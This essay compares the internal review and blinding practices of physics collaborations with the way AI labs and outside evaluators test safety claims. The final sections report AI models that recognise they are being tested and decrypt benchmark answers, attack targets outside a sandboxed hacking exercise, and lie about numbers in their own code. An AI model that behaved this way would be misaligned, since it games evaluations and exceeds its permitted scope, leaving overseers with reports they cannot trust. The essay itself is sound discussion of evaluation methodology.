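# What the review procedures of large physics collaborations could teach frontier AI safety research

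## How do physics collaborations and AI labs produce the results that need checking?

The largest experiments in particle physics and gravitational-wave astronomy use instruments so expensive that only a few of each kind exist. Hundreds or thousands of physicists from many universities form a collaboration to build and run each instrument, and they sign its papers together. Few outsiders could repeat the measurements, so the collaboration checks its own results before anyone else sees them. It hides the answer from analysts until they have settled their method, has separate teams repeat the work, appoints committees to challenge the claim, and controls who may present it.

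Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also produce results that are hard to check. For example, a lab may state publicly that its new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. Hardly anyone outside the lab can repeat the tests behind that statement, and a mistake in it could do far more harm than a mistaken claim to have discovered a particle. Whether the physicists' procedures would help depends partly on how each field produces its results.

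### What a collaboration is

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring in which beams of protons collide. Two general-purpose detectors, CMS and ATLAS, record the collisions. The CMS Collaboration has over 6,000 members, including physicists, engineers, technicians and students, at 286 institutes in more than 60 countries.

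CERN built the collider, but outside institutes built most of the detectors. Hoffmann (2012), in *The Role of Open and Global Communication in Particle Physics*, put these institutes' share of the resources for the LHC experiments at about 80%, with CERN providing the rest. An institute that joins signs a memorandum of understanding, builds components, pays towards running costs and sends people to staff shifts. The memorandum is not legally binding, and the collaboration is not a legal entity. CERN's general conditions for taking part are binding, however, according to Wells (2022), in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*. The arrangement probably holds together largely because no institute could build such a detector alone.

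Nobody in a large physics collaboration has much power to give orders. The highest body at CMS is the Collaboration Board, where the collaboration's rules give an equal vote to every full member institute with at least three physicists paying into the running costs. ATLAS has a similar board, which elects the collaboration's leader for three years and can re-elect that person only by a two-thirds majority. The leader's title, "spokesperson", is fairly literal. Nautilus' *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* describes Fabiola Gianotti, who held the post at ATLAS from 2009 to 2013, as speaking for the collaboration without commanding it.

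LIGO, whose detectors in the United States measure tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, has its own version of this. More than 1,600 scientists take part, by the count in the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run*. The bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) contain several rules that bear on checking:

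- Every member has free and equal access to the detector data, on condition of following the rules for its use and publication.
- Every group must share its data, software and analysis results with the rest of the collaboration.
- Members must keep unpublished results confidential from outsiders.
- Groups get seats on the governing council in proportion to their work, one for every five full-time people's worth of effort, rounded up.
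- The council elects the spokesperson by secret ballot for two years and can remove that person by a two-thirds vote.
- The division in charge of observations must set up review committees and see that they examine analyses thoroughly.

Before a physics collaboration's paper goes out, it has many potential critics, all of them members of the collaboration. A member at a small university can open the same files as the people who made the discovery, and can object to the paper.

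Outsiders do have authority over these experiments, but mostly over their approval and progress. At CERN, a committee of independent international experts, the LHCC, reviews each proposed experiment and then its progress reports. Its members compare progress with agreed milestones and report delays to CERN and the funding agencies. A Research Board under CERN's director general uses their advice when deciding whether to approve an experiment. Wells describes the remit as proposals, progress and resources. The collaboration is the first to check whether a particular bump in a graph is real.

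### Why the checking happens inside

The simplest reason is that there is only one LHC. It took data from 2009 to 2026, and its upgraded successor in the same tunnel will start producing collisions in 2030. Until then, nobody, including CERN, can collect more LHC data.

Even the existing record is incomplete. At the design rate, about a billion collisions happen in each detector every second, and Hoffmann reports that ATLAS can keep 100 to 200 of them. Electronics and software choose which to keep, using criteria that physicists set in advance. They discard the rest, so nobody can recover those collisions later if the criteria were wrong.

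A journal referee is in a weak position to find errors of this sort, because the referee receives only a manuscript. The result depends on roughly 10 million gigabytes of data for each year of running, by Hoffmann's figures, as well as the calibration of some 100 million detecting elements and software that many people wrote over many years. A good referee can test the argument and ask for more plots, but cannot easily tell whether someone misread the behaviour of one layer of the detector. Collaborations also release data to the public, so outsiders can redo some analyses, but they know less about the instrument and usually do this after the announcement.

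CERN has one strong external check by design. ATLAS and CMS are independent, differently built experiments that compete for discoveries, and Hoffmann calls the pair the ultimate quality control on any finding of new physics. Gravitational-wave astronomy has less of this kind of check. LIGO already works jointly with Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, and the three collaborations plan to merge into one consortium, IGWN, which expects to be fully operational in early 2027. As the detectors' owners work more as one group, catching errors depends more on that group's internal review.

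### How thousands of people come to agree

Sociologists and historians have studied large physics collaborations for decades, and they do not entirely agree on what they saw. The best-known study, Knorr-Cetina's *How Superorganisms Change* (1995), compared a collaboration to an insect colony, a "superorganism" in which the individual largely disappears as the author of knowledge. A physicist who gives a conference talk speaks for the whole group and may have had no direct part in the work.

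Knorr-Cetina was most struck by how seldom anyone openly decided anything. Members reported to each other constantly, in meetings, over lunch and on the bus, until one course of action looked obvious. In one example from 1989, the head of online operations worried that an ageing computer might not last through the next period of data-taking. Instead of calling for a decision, the physicist tried to get the manufacturer's figures on how often such machines fail at each age. The figures would give others something definite to reason about, though they would not settle the matter. Formal votes often ratified what people already accepted.

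Between 2006 and 2010, ATLAS held around 40,000 meetings, with almost 190,000 documented contributions. Hoffmann defends the habit as an excellent way to avoid errors, though that is an insider's judgement, and the number of meetings doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Still, someone who has to present the same analysis repeatedly to people who know the detector has many chances to hear that it is wrong.

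Knorr-Cetina thought physics collaborations relied on trust where other organizations rely on hierarchy and rules. But the ATLAS members interviewed for *Organizational complexity in big science* (Merz and Sorgner, 2022) typically described the collaboration as bureaucratic. Members of an earlier experiment might have discussed a few candidates and voted, but ATLAS has a search committee, a shortlist and a proper election, "just like in parliament", as one senior scientist put it. New results also pass through more approval steps than they used to. The interviewees found these procedures cumbersome but thought they kept things in order. Merz and Sorgner argue that the rules protect equality, because in a group of 3,000 an informal system would favour the people with the best connections.

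Thirty interviews in one collaboration can't show how all collaborations work, and the two studies looked at groups of very different sizes. They may both be right. If so, the formal review that AI researchers might want to copy was built on a much older habit of sharing work, and it's unclear whether the rules would be as effective without that habit.

The historian Peter Galison treats the same change as a question of government. Collaborations acquired constitutions, separated powers and representative votes, but *Governing Epistemology* points to a limit on their resemblance to governments. A tax that a parliament passes by a narrow majority is still law, whereas a collaboration cannot announce that 52% of its members believe in the Higgs boson and 48% do not. Its members need a way to endorse a specific statement while still disagreeing about other things, and Galison thinks physicists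 manage this through local coordination.

They also disagree about when to publish. Before LIGO, several groups searched for gravitational waves with heavy metal bars that a passing wave would set vibrating. One bar could not produce a finding alone, so physicists had to combine the records of two. Collins (1998), in *The Meaning of Data*, studied groups in Louisiana, in Frascati near Rome and in Perth that depended on one another for this. The Frascati and Perth groups were willing to publish the combined data earlier than the Louisiana group was. Collins describes an Italian "evidential collectivism", in which a group publishes a suggestive result and lets the wider field judge it, and an American "evidential individualism", in which the group must first be sure what the result means. The two sides disagreed about whose job it is to catch mistakes, and more data would not have settled that.

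This way of working also shapes authorship. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors. Nine of the paper's 33 pages covered the experiment and its data, and the rest listed names. The teams saw no fair way to divide the credit, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). Galison pointed out in a talk that such conventions are a choice, since the public knows who directed a Hollywood film but not who led the design of the Boeing 747, according to Joho the Blog's *Peter Galison on The Collective Author* (2012). The convention also gives a collaboration leverage over its members, because a group expelled from LIGO loses the right to sign the collaboration's papers.

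### How a lab makes a safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, or that its safeguards are adequate. It usually starts with the lab's own staff, who run evaluations during training or soon after. An evaluation is a set of tasks or probes with a scoring rule, such as a list of virology questions or a simulated office in which the model has a chance to cheat. The staff compare the scores with thresholds in the lab's own safety policy, then write a report, often called a "system card" or "model card". The lab's management decides whether to release the model, within the limits the law sets at the time.

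Sometimes a lab gives an outside research organisation or a government body access to the model for a limited period, and may include its findings in the report. The lab normally decides who gets access, for how long and how much they may see. The equivalent at CERN would be one institute that owned the collider, the detector and the data, chose the reviewers and had a product to sell.

Safety claims come in three kinds, and they need different evidence.

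- A danger is absent. A lab might report that a model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that it shows no tendency to sabotage the people overseeing it. The evidence is that testers looked and found nothing, so its worth depends on how hard they looked. Physicists who find nothing publish an upper limit, the largest size the effect could have at a stated confidence. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent.
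- A danger is present. A lab might report that a model broke into a computer system during a test, or lied to its user about what it had done. One well-documented case can show that the model is able to do it. How often it would happen in ordinary use is a harder question, and so is whether something odd in the test provoked it.
- A safeguard works. A lab might report that a filter stops users from getting weapons instructions out of a model that does know them. The claim is about the barrier, and it rests on people having tried to get past it. A new trick can overturn it the next day.

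Physics collaborations win prizes for discoveries, and much of their review exists to stop them from announcing effects that aren't there. An AI lab that wants to release a model would usually prefer that its safety tests find no dangers, so the worry is more often that testers missed one. A procedure that makes people slower to announce findings could make that problem worse.

Several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain founded the first in 2023 and the United States followed; both institutes have since changed their names. The institutes have their own technical staff but depend on the labs for access to varying degrees.

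### Where the two fields differ

ATLAS and CMS compete hard for discoveries, but they exchange technology and neither can put the other out of business. AI labs compete for customers and investors. A lab that delays a release to investigate a worrying result may lose them to one that doesn't, and a lab that lets a rival's staff examine its model may reveal how the model was built.

AI labs also keep their training data and methods secret, and usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Any member of LIGO, by contrast, can open any of the detector's data. Some of the labs' secrecy is for safety, since thieves could misuse stolen weights and a model can learn the answers to published test questions. Whatever the reason, the secrecy keeps would-be checkers from examining this material.

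Physics collaborations and AI labs also work on different timescales. Hoffmann puts the life of a large collaboration at about four decades, half for construction and half for use, and the mass of the Higgs boson doesn't change while reviewers check a measurement of it. An AI lab may replace a model within months, so a careful year-long review could reach a sound verdict on a model that few people still use.

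Unlike the protons in a physics experiment, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it may lead the model to behave differently than it would with real users.

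## How does blinding work in physics, and does it reduce bias?

Physicists who analyse collisions usually expect a particular result, because a theory predicts it or an earlier experiment found it. Experimenter's bias is the unintended effect of that expectation on the result they get. The usual defence is blinding, in which the analysts settle their whole method before they see the result.

### How honest analysts get biased answers

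Most of what a detector records is uninteresting, so analysts filter it with selection rules called cuts. A cut might discard every event in which a particle's energy falls below some value. Often a range of values would work about equally well, but each gives a slightly different result. An analyst who can see the result may unknowingly choose the value that gives the expected answer.

Suppose an analyst can choose among four equally defensible sets of cuts, each giving an unbiased, independent estimate with the same amount of noise. If the analyst keeps the most favourable estimate, it will be biased by about one standard error, on average, in the direction the analyst hoped for. The bias is usually smaller in practice, because different cuts on one dataset keep mostly the same events, so their estimates are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the bias would be about a third of a standard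 error.

Small choices can still add up to a false signal. In *Blind Analyses*, Oser (2010) imagined a graduate student with 2,500 events and ten cuts to set. The best theoretical value for each cut is about 0.90, but the theory isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.88 from 0.92, so the student picks whichever value in that range makes the hoped-for signal look strongest. Oser simulated this on 1,000 fake datasets that contained no signal. On average, the tuning produced an apparent signal of 1.1 sigma, or 1.1 times the typical size of a random fluctuation. It raised the chance of a 3-sigma signal, which is enough to interest physicists, from 0.2% to 4.5%.

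Klein and Roodman write in their 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, that searches for rare events are perhaps even more prone to bias. The whole result may depend on a handful of events, and nearly every event has some oddity that could justify keeping or rejecting it. In the 1960s, physicists reported that the mass peak of a particle called the A2 was split in two. By Oser's account, they had discarded whole runs of data in which the split did not appear, and the detector was so complicated that they could always find some fault with those runs.

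Klein and Roodman think the most common bias comes from deciding when to stop looking for mistakes. An analyst who gets a strange answer looks for mistakes and probably finds some, while one who gets the expected answer publishes it with the mistakes still in it. In 1915 Einstein and Wander de Haas measured how the magnetism of iron relates to the rotation of its electrons. Their theory predicted a value of 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Oser says they knew their apparatus had problems but thought they had dealt with them once the answer agreed with the theory.

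### Ways to hide the answer

Frank Dunnington used one of the earliest blind methods in 1932 to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked the machinist to make this angle roughly 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value, and he measured it only after finishing everything else. Few modern experiments depend so directly on one number, so physicists have had to find other information to hide.

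Around 1990, experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory used a hidden signal box in its search for a decay of the neutral kaon into a muon and an electron, which the accepted theory forbade. The muon and electron from such a decay would together have the kaon's mass and almost no momentum sideways to the beam. The physicists drew a box around that region on a plot of the two quantities and agreed not to look inside. They tuned their cuts on events outside the box and opened it only once the cuts were final. The box was empty, so they published an upper limit on the decay's rate.

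Analysts using this method also need to predict, from the events around the box, how many background events it should contain. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a few events inside it are signal or background. It's sensible to draw the box larger than necessary, since they can shrink it while still blind but cannot enlarge it.

**The hidden answer.** A box is no use for measuring a quantity precisely, because the analysts need to study the signal itself. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, was measuring a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments disagreed about its size, and theorists' predictions varied widely. KTeV's physicists altered their fitting program so that it displayed only this:

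hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

The computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and hid both. C came from a bell curve at least 30 times wider than the precision KTeV was aiming for, so the physicists could learn almost nothing about the true value from the number on the screen. They could change a cut and see how far the result moved, but because the sign was hidden, they couldn't tell whether it had moved up or down.

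A graph can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. BaBar, an experiment in California, compared how particles called B mesons and their antimatter counterparts decay over time, and plotting the two curves side by side would show the difference. The physicists hid this difference by flipping one curve and shifting both by a secret amount. They later found that plotting both kinds of particle as a single curve was enough to hide it.

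**Adding and removing events.** If the answer is a count, analysts can simply count, so the count itself has to be wrong. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada detected neutrinos from the Sun by the neutrons they knocked loose. For its second measurement, the collaboration mixed in an unknown number of neutrons that other particles, cosmic-ray muons, had knocked loose. It also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. Analysts who thought the count looked too low had no way of knowing whether it really was. (Blind injections, which test whether a collaboration recognises a fake signal, use fake data for a different purpose.)

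**Fixing the method on a subsample.** The analysts freely develop their method on a small part of the data, then apply it unchanged to the rest. LIGO used 10% of its data this way in an early search and left that part out of the final result. This prevents analysts from tuning their cuts to chance fluctuations in the full dataset, but by itself it does little else. It also fails if the sample isn't typical, for example because part of the detector was switched off on the other days.

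### The muon g-2 clock

Fermilab's muon g-2 experiment probably has the most thorough blinding of any described here. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny spinning magnet. In a magnetic field, its axis rotates at a rate that depends slightly on every kind of particle, including any that physicists haven't discovered. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured a rate that differed from the theoretical prediction, so everyone at Fermilab knew that confirming the discrepancy would be exciting.

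The experiment timed the rotation with an electronic clock, and its physicists hid the clock's speed. A runner's coach with a stopwatch that ticks at an unknown rate can still tell whether the runner's laps are consistent, but not how fast they are. The g-2 analysts were in a similar position, and the procedure had several steps:

1. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration moved the clock from its nominal 40 MHz to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. The smallest possible shift was ten times the disagreement between Brookhaven's result and the theory. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that only two people, neither of them members, knew the real frequency.
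2. They covered the clock's crate, locked the collaboration out of it and checked it every week, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020). A second secret clock let the collaboration monitor the first one's stability without learning its speed.
3. Five teams analysed the data, and each added its own secret offset in software, so that no team could steer towards another's answer.
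4. After each group had finished and other physicists had reviewed its work, all of them switched to a common secret offset and compared results. Two of the seven analyses in the final average then fixed minor problems, which moved them by a few parts per billion.
5. The collaboration froze every part of the calculation, and only then learned the frequency.

The final result came out in June 2025, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion, less than a quarter of Brookhaven's. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result agreed well with the experiment's earlier ones. The longer *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the blinding procedure.

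Blinding did not prevent ordinary mistakes. While preparing its final result, the collaboration found three things to correct in its earlier blinded results, including a sign error. Together the corrections moved its published 2023 result by 98 parts per billion, about half of that result's stated uncertainty. But the physicists settled the corrections before unblinding the new data, so they could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

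The theoretical prediction also had a bias problem. One way of calculating it combines published measurements from many other experiments, and physicists must decide how much weight to give each. One defensible choice favours three measurements from the KLOE experiment, which give a lower prediction, and another favours a measurement from BaBar, which gives a higher one. Keshavarzi, Nomura and colleagues (2024) note in *Muon g-2* that this difference in weighting was the main reason two leading calculations differed by about as much as their final uncertainty.

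Keshavarzi and colleagues hid the output of their own calculation because anyone can download the data it uses. Someone outside the group picks secret numbers that distort every graph and total the program produces. At the end, that person first reveals just enough for the group to compare different parts of the calculation. The group then freezes its method and receives the rest. Keshavarzi and colleagues say this was the first blinding scheme for such a calculation, even though the choices involved had been affecting a possible discovery for years.

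### When the collaboration looks

In a large collaboration, blinding also lets internal reviewers judge a method before anyone knows whether it gives a welcome answer. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) describes how this worked at BaBar. Analysts presented their work while it was still blind, made changes in response to criticism, and unblinded it when a wider analysis group or an internal review committee was satisfied. BaBar's members had reservations about blinding at first, but it became their standard practice.

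CMS follows a similar sequence. Usually at least two teams carry out the analysis independently and compare results in a region where they expect only background. They look at the region where a signal might be only after those results agree and the wider collaboration has approved the analysis. The collaboration then examines the result again before making it public. Blinding also prevents early leaks, because nobody knows the result until the data are unblinded. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) lists preventing accidental release among the aims of a good scheme.

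Blinding does not oblige anyone to publish a number they know is wrong. Oser's *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) says the unwritten rule for results that are obviously wrong after unblinding is to change nothing unless people would think you stupid not to. It advises collaborations to write down in advance which checks they will do after unblinding. If they do correct something, they should publish both answers and say that the corrected one is not blind.

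### How much bias was there to remove?

The evidence that physicists were biased in the first place is suggestive but rather thin. One standard example is a set of 14 measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson. Chi-squared, which measures how far results scatter compared with their stated uncertainties, should have been around 13 for these measurements (13 degrees of freedom), but it was 4.5. Roodman points out that agreement this close, or closer, happens by chance only 1.5% of the time.

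That might mean that analysts kept working until their results agreed. But physicists who were cautious and overstated their uncertainties would produce the same pattern. Particle physics also has many sets of measurements, and a few will agree this well by chance.

In a broader test, Klein and Roodman compared about 80 historical measurements of four quantities, including the neutron's lifetime, with both the accepted value at the time and the modern one. Chi-squared was 131 against the old values and 250 against the modern ones, so the measurements were closer overall to the values accepted at the time. Experimenter's bias would explain this, but Klein and Roodman acknowledge that a series of experiments sharing the faults of a single technique would too. They also acknowledge that they selected the four quantities.

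The search for fractional charge is a more dramatic case. Quarks have charges of one third or two thirds of an electron's, but nobody had seen one on its own. In 1977 William Fairbank's group at Stanford reported fractional charges on two tiny levitated niobium balls after twelve years of work, according to Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977). The group published more such results in 1981. The physicist Luis Alvarez then suggested adding a secret random number to each measured charge and subtracting it only when the analysis was complete. By Oser's account, the group tried this on new data and found no charges of one third after subtracting the random numbers.

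*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives a slightly different account, in which the group published no further results on free quarks after Alvarez's suggestion. Both accounts could be true if the group ran the blind test but never published the result.

The fractional charges might also have had a cause unrelated to bias. Europhysics News (1977) reported that physicists in Genoa doing a similar experiment believed they would have seen many false fractional charges if they hadn't spun their specimens and varied the distance between their electrodes. The Stanford group did neither. However, blinding shouldn't remove an error of that kind, because adding a secret number to a measurement doesn't change how the apparatus behaves. If the fractional charges did disappear when the analysts couldn't see the true values, selective analysis is the better explanation, unless the new data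 also differed in some other way.

Other cases have the same weakness. In the 1980s several experiments reported gamma rays from an object called Cygnus X-3, mostly at 3 or 4 sigma, and later experiments with blind analyses found none. But the later detectors were also far more sensitive, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to blinding.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether blinding reduces bias, with some teams analysing a dataset blind and others analysing it openly. Klein and Roodman cite no such test and describe the evidence as circumstantial. Blinding does block the kind of tuning in Oser's simulation, because analysts can't steer towards a number they can't see, but how much bias it has kept out of published physics is unknown.

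### The case against blinding

Golub thinks in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) that physicists adopted blinding to solve a problem they may not have. Medical researchers needed it because patients, unlike particles, respond to what their doctors expect. Golub observes that the big jumps in Klein and Roodman's historical measurements came with big improvements in accuracy, which suggests that the jumps came from new techniques rather than the end of a bias. Golub also thinks blinding makes systematic errors harder to find and surprises harder to follow up.

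Golub is right that the historical evidence is weak, but the examples of blinding's drawbacks are less convincing. In one, KTeV had to give up its secret sign early to study its systematic errors, but KTeV kept its secret constant hidden until a week before announcing the result, so it stayed blind to the answer. In another, a group in Irvine, California, tested Newton's law of gravity while someone outside the group kept the exact mass of one test object secret. The group published its blind result and later an improved one. Golub treats this as publishing an analysis known to be wrong, but a result that can be improved need not be wrong, and readers could see both.

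Unlike with most other errors, nobody can estimate the size of experimenter's bias afterwards. Physicists can measure a detector's miscalibration and correct for it, but they have no way to measure how much harder they would have looked for mistakes if the answer had been different. Blinding seems worth a modest delay to remove that doubt, especially for an experiment that others may not repeat for decades.

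The worry about surprises is more serious. The physicist Burton Richter recalled searching for a rare decay of the pion and focusing entirely on reducing the background, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was extremely rare if it happened at all. Then Richter heard that CERN had seen it at a rate about 100 times higher than that experiment allowed. The signal had been visible in Richter's own data from the first day. Richter doesn't mention blinding, but a hidden signal box could easily cause the same failure. Klein and Roodman reply that analysts who explore a subsample openly would notice a signal that large.

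Searches for new particles are harder to blind because nobody knows the particle's mass, and therefore which data to hide. Roodman thinks these searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, as physicists have often found bumps in a graph that later turned out to be nothing. Sometimes they can estimate the background separately and fix their cuts before looking for any bump. Otherwise they can divide the data. Oser describes a group that collided heavy ions and thought it had found a new particle. The group then took new data and hid part of it while studying the rest. When the group compared the two parts, the supposed particle did not hold up.

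Some analyses may be unsuitable for blinding. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method can work when people inspect events one by one and decide which are real, because the inspectors see the information that blinding is meant to hide.

### The airplane event

In 2003, a blind LIGO search picked up a kind of noise that nobody had planned for. The search was for short bursts of gravitational waves, and it used two detectors at Hanford, Washington, and one at Livingston, Louisiana. The analysts fixed all their cuts on a sample of data that they then excluded from the result. When they opened the remaining ten days of data, one event passed every cut. They had expected 0.05 such events from chance, so the probability of seeing one by accident was about 5%.

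The analysts treated the signal as a candidate and checked the other instruments at the site. Microphones at Hanford had picked up a loud noise lasting tens of seconds, whose pitch changed from building to building as it would if an aircraft were passing overhead. Earlier tests with deliberate noise showed that a sound this loud could account for the signal in both Hanford detectors. The Livingston signal was much weaker and looked like an ordinary fluctuation that happened to occur at the same time. Private planes weren't allowed to fly over Hanford, so the analysts had not set up a rule to exclude noise from them. According to *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017), the pilot was lost.

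The collaboration had to decide what to do with an event that everyone knew was caused by an airplane. Its blind procedure did not allow adding a new cut in response to the result. Weinstein describes a "religious war" between statistical purists and others, including the people who had built the detectors, who thought it was too early in the experiment for strict blinding.

In the end they discarded all the periods when a microphone at Hanford recorded unusually loud noise, setting the threshold far below the level the airplane had reached. These periods made up 0.7% of the data and included the event. *Upper limits on gravitational wave bursts in LIGO's second science run* reports this decision and explains why it was a problem. Analysts who are free to look for a reason to reject each candidate will sometimes discard a real gravitational wave, and their upper limit will be too strict.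 The physicists simulated how often this might happen, given the other reasons they could have found, and calculated the limit at 92% confidence to be sure of at least 90%. The published limit, 0.26 strong bursts a day, was therefore slightly looser than if they had simply removed the event.

This seems a good model for breaking a blind procedure. The physicists had a testable physical explanation, applied the new rule to all the data, not just the inconvenient event, and weakened their claim to account for the change.

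LIGO still does not claim that its searches are truly blind. It has to alert astronomers within a minute or two of a possible signal, so that they can point their telescopes at the source before it fades, which means looking at the result early. Its physicists also keep discovering new problems with the detectors and have to deal with each one as it appears. Weinstein warns that unblinded searches leave a lot of room for subtle bias, but also that a truly blind analysis can be dangerous, particularly when physicists do not yet understand their detector well.

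## Can AI safety evaluations be run blind?

People who test AI models use the word "blind" for three arrangements. In the first, the lab doesn't know the questions before its model answers them. In the second, the people or programs that grade the answers aren't told which model wrote them. In the third, the model is given no indication that it is being tested.

Only blind grading serves the same purpose as blinding in physics, which is to stop analysts from steering towards the answer they expect. Keeping the questions from the lab stops it from preparing for the test, and hiding the test from the model stops the model from behaving differently because it knows it is being tested. A safety claim may need all three, because they prevent different mistakes. The "double-blind evaluation" that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 only keeps the questions from the lab.

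### Keeping the questions from the lab

A model that saw a test's questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of contamination in about half of 31 models. It can easily happen by accident. An outside evaluator usually has to send its questions to the lab's servers, and if the lab keeps a record of them, they may end up in the training data for its next model. Labs can promise not to keep records, but evaluators have to trust them.

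A lab might also have a motive to influence the result of a safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a lab that knew the questions could train its model to behave safely on those tasks only, or to hide an ability. A model can sometimes find the answers by itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, and decrypted the answers.

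Evaluators could keep their questions secret by running the model on their own computers, but then the lab would have to hand over the model's weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs something the other has good reason to keep secret. They think existing arrangements do too little to protect the evaluator's privacy.

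*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem. DeepMind's partners were AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI models; Singapore's AI safety institute; OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software; and MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

The trial used a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that even the machine's owner can't read. Its chip also contains secret numbers from the manufacturer, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can compare the fingerprint with the one they expect, and so check that the software isn't a version that secretly copies their questions. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose goes roughly like this:

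1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties ask for the signed fingerprint and check it.
3. The lab uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, along with any code they need. Either may hide parts of its code from the other, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
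4. Both parties approve the code. The enclave runs it and gives the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

AVERI used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, with questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and Britain's safety institute, in 2024, had used only public material.

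The trial showed that two organisations can run a test this way, but Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so it didn't show how safe the model is. They found that the legal agreements and the code review were bigger obstacles than the computing.

The trial also required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users only if the company that runs the computers and the company that made the chips don't collude against them. Here Google ran the computers, supplied the model and provided the service that verified the signed fingerprint. Some of its code for running the model was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say future work will revisit them.

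Even a perfect enclave wouldn't show that customers get the model the evaluator tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a lab could submit one version and release another. Publishing a fingerprint of the tested weights would help, but only if someone outside the lab could check it against the released model.

Secret questions have drawbacks too. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks raise problems of trust. Outsiders can't judge whether questions they haven't seen are fair or hard enough. Secrecy also doesn't completely prevent a lab from preparing for the test. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts in each language alongside the 12,000 private ones, and a lab could train its model on the practice set. MLCommons warns that doing well on the benchmark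 doesn't mean a model is safe.

It may be simpler for both sides to trust a third party. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, announced a voluntary programme called AITE in which it plays this role. Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it. Labs submit their models, and NIST scores every model by the same method without letting any of them train on the data. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of testing. The first three tasks are all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't test safety claims yet. The same arrangement could work for safety claims if labs were willing to submit their models.

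### What graders can get wrong

AVERI's own staff graded Gemini's answers and presumably knew whose answers they were reading. That matters if graders and analysts have a lot of room for judgement, and they seem to. UK AISI, Britain's safety institute, reports that earlier testing exercises showed that small changes in method can greatly affect the outcome.

A good example is UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Both figures are useful, but a lab could make Astra look reckless or fairly well behaved by publishing only one of them.

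The wording of a grading question can matter just as much. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can tell tests from real use by asking them about conversation transcripts in up to 20 different ways. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of conversations from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where the same conversations came from. Li and colleagues concluded that biases from choices like this can be larger than the differences between models.

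Expectations can also affect how people read results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model rarely cheated, so when an automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had lied about the numbers in its own code. Someone who expected Fable to be dishonest would probably have believed the grader sooner. Klein and Roodman described the same problem in physics.

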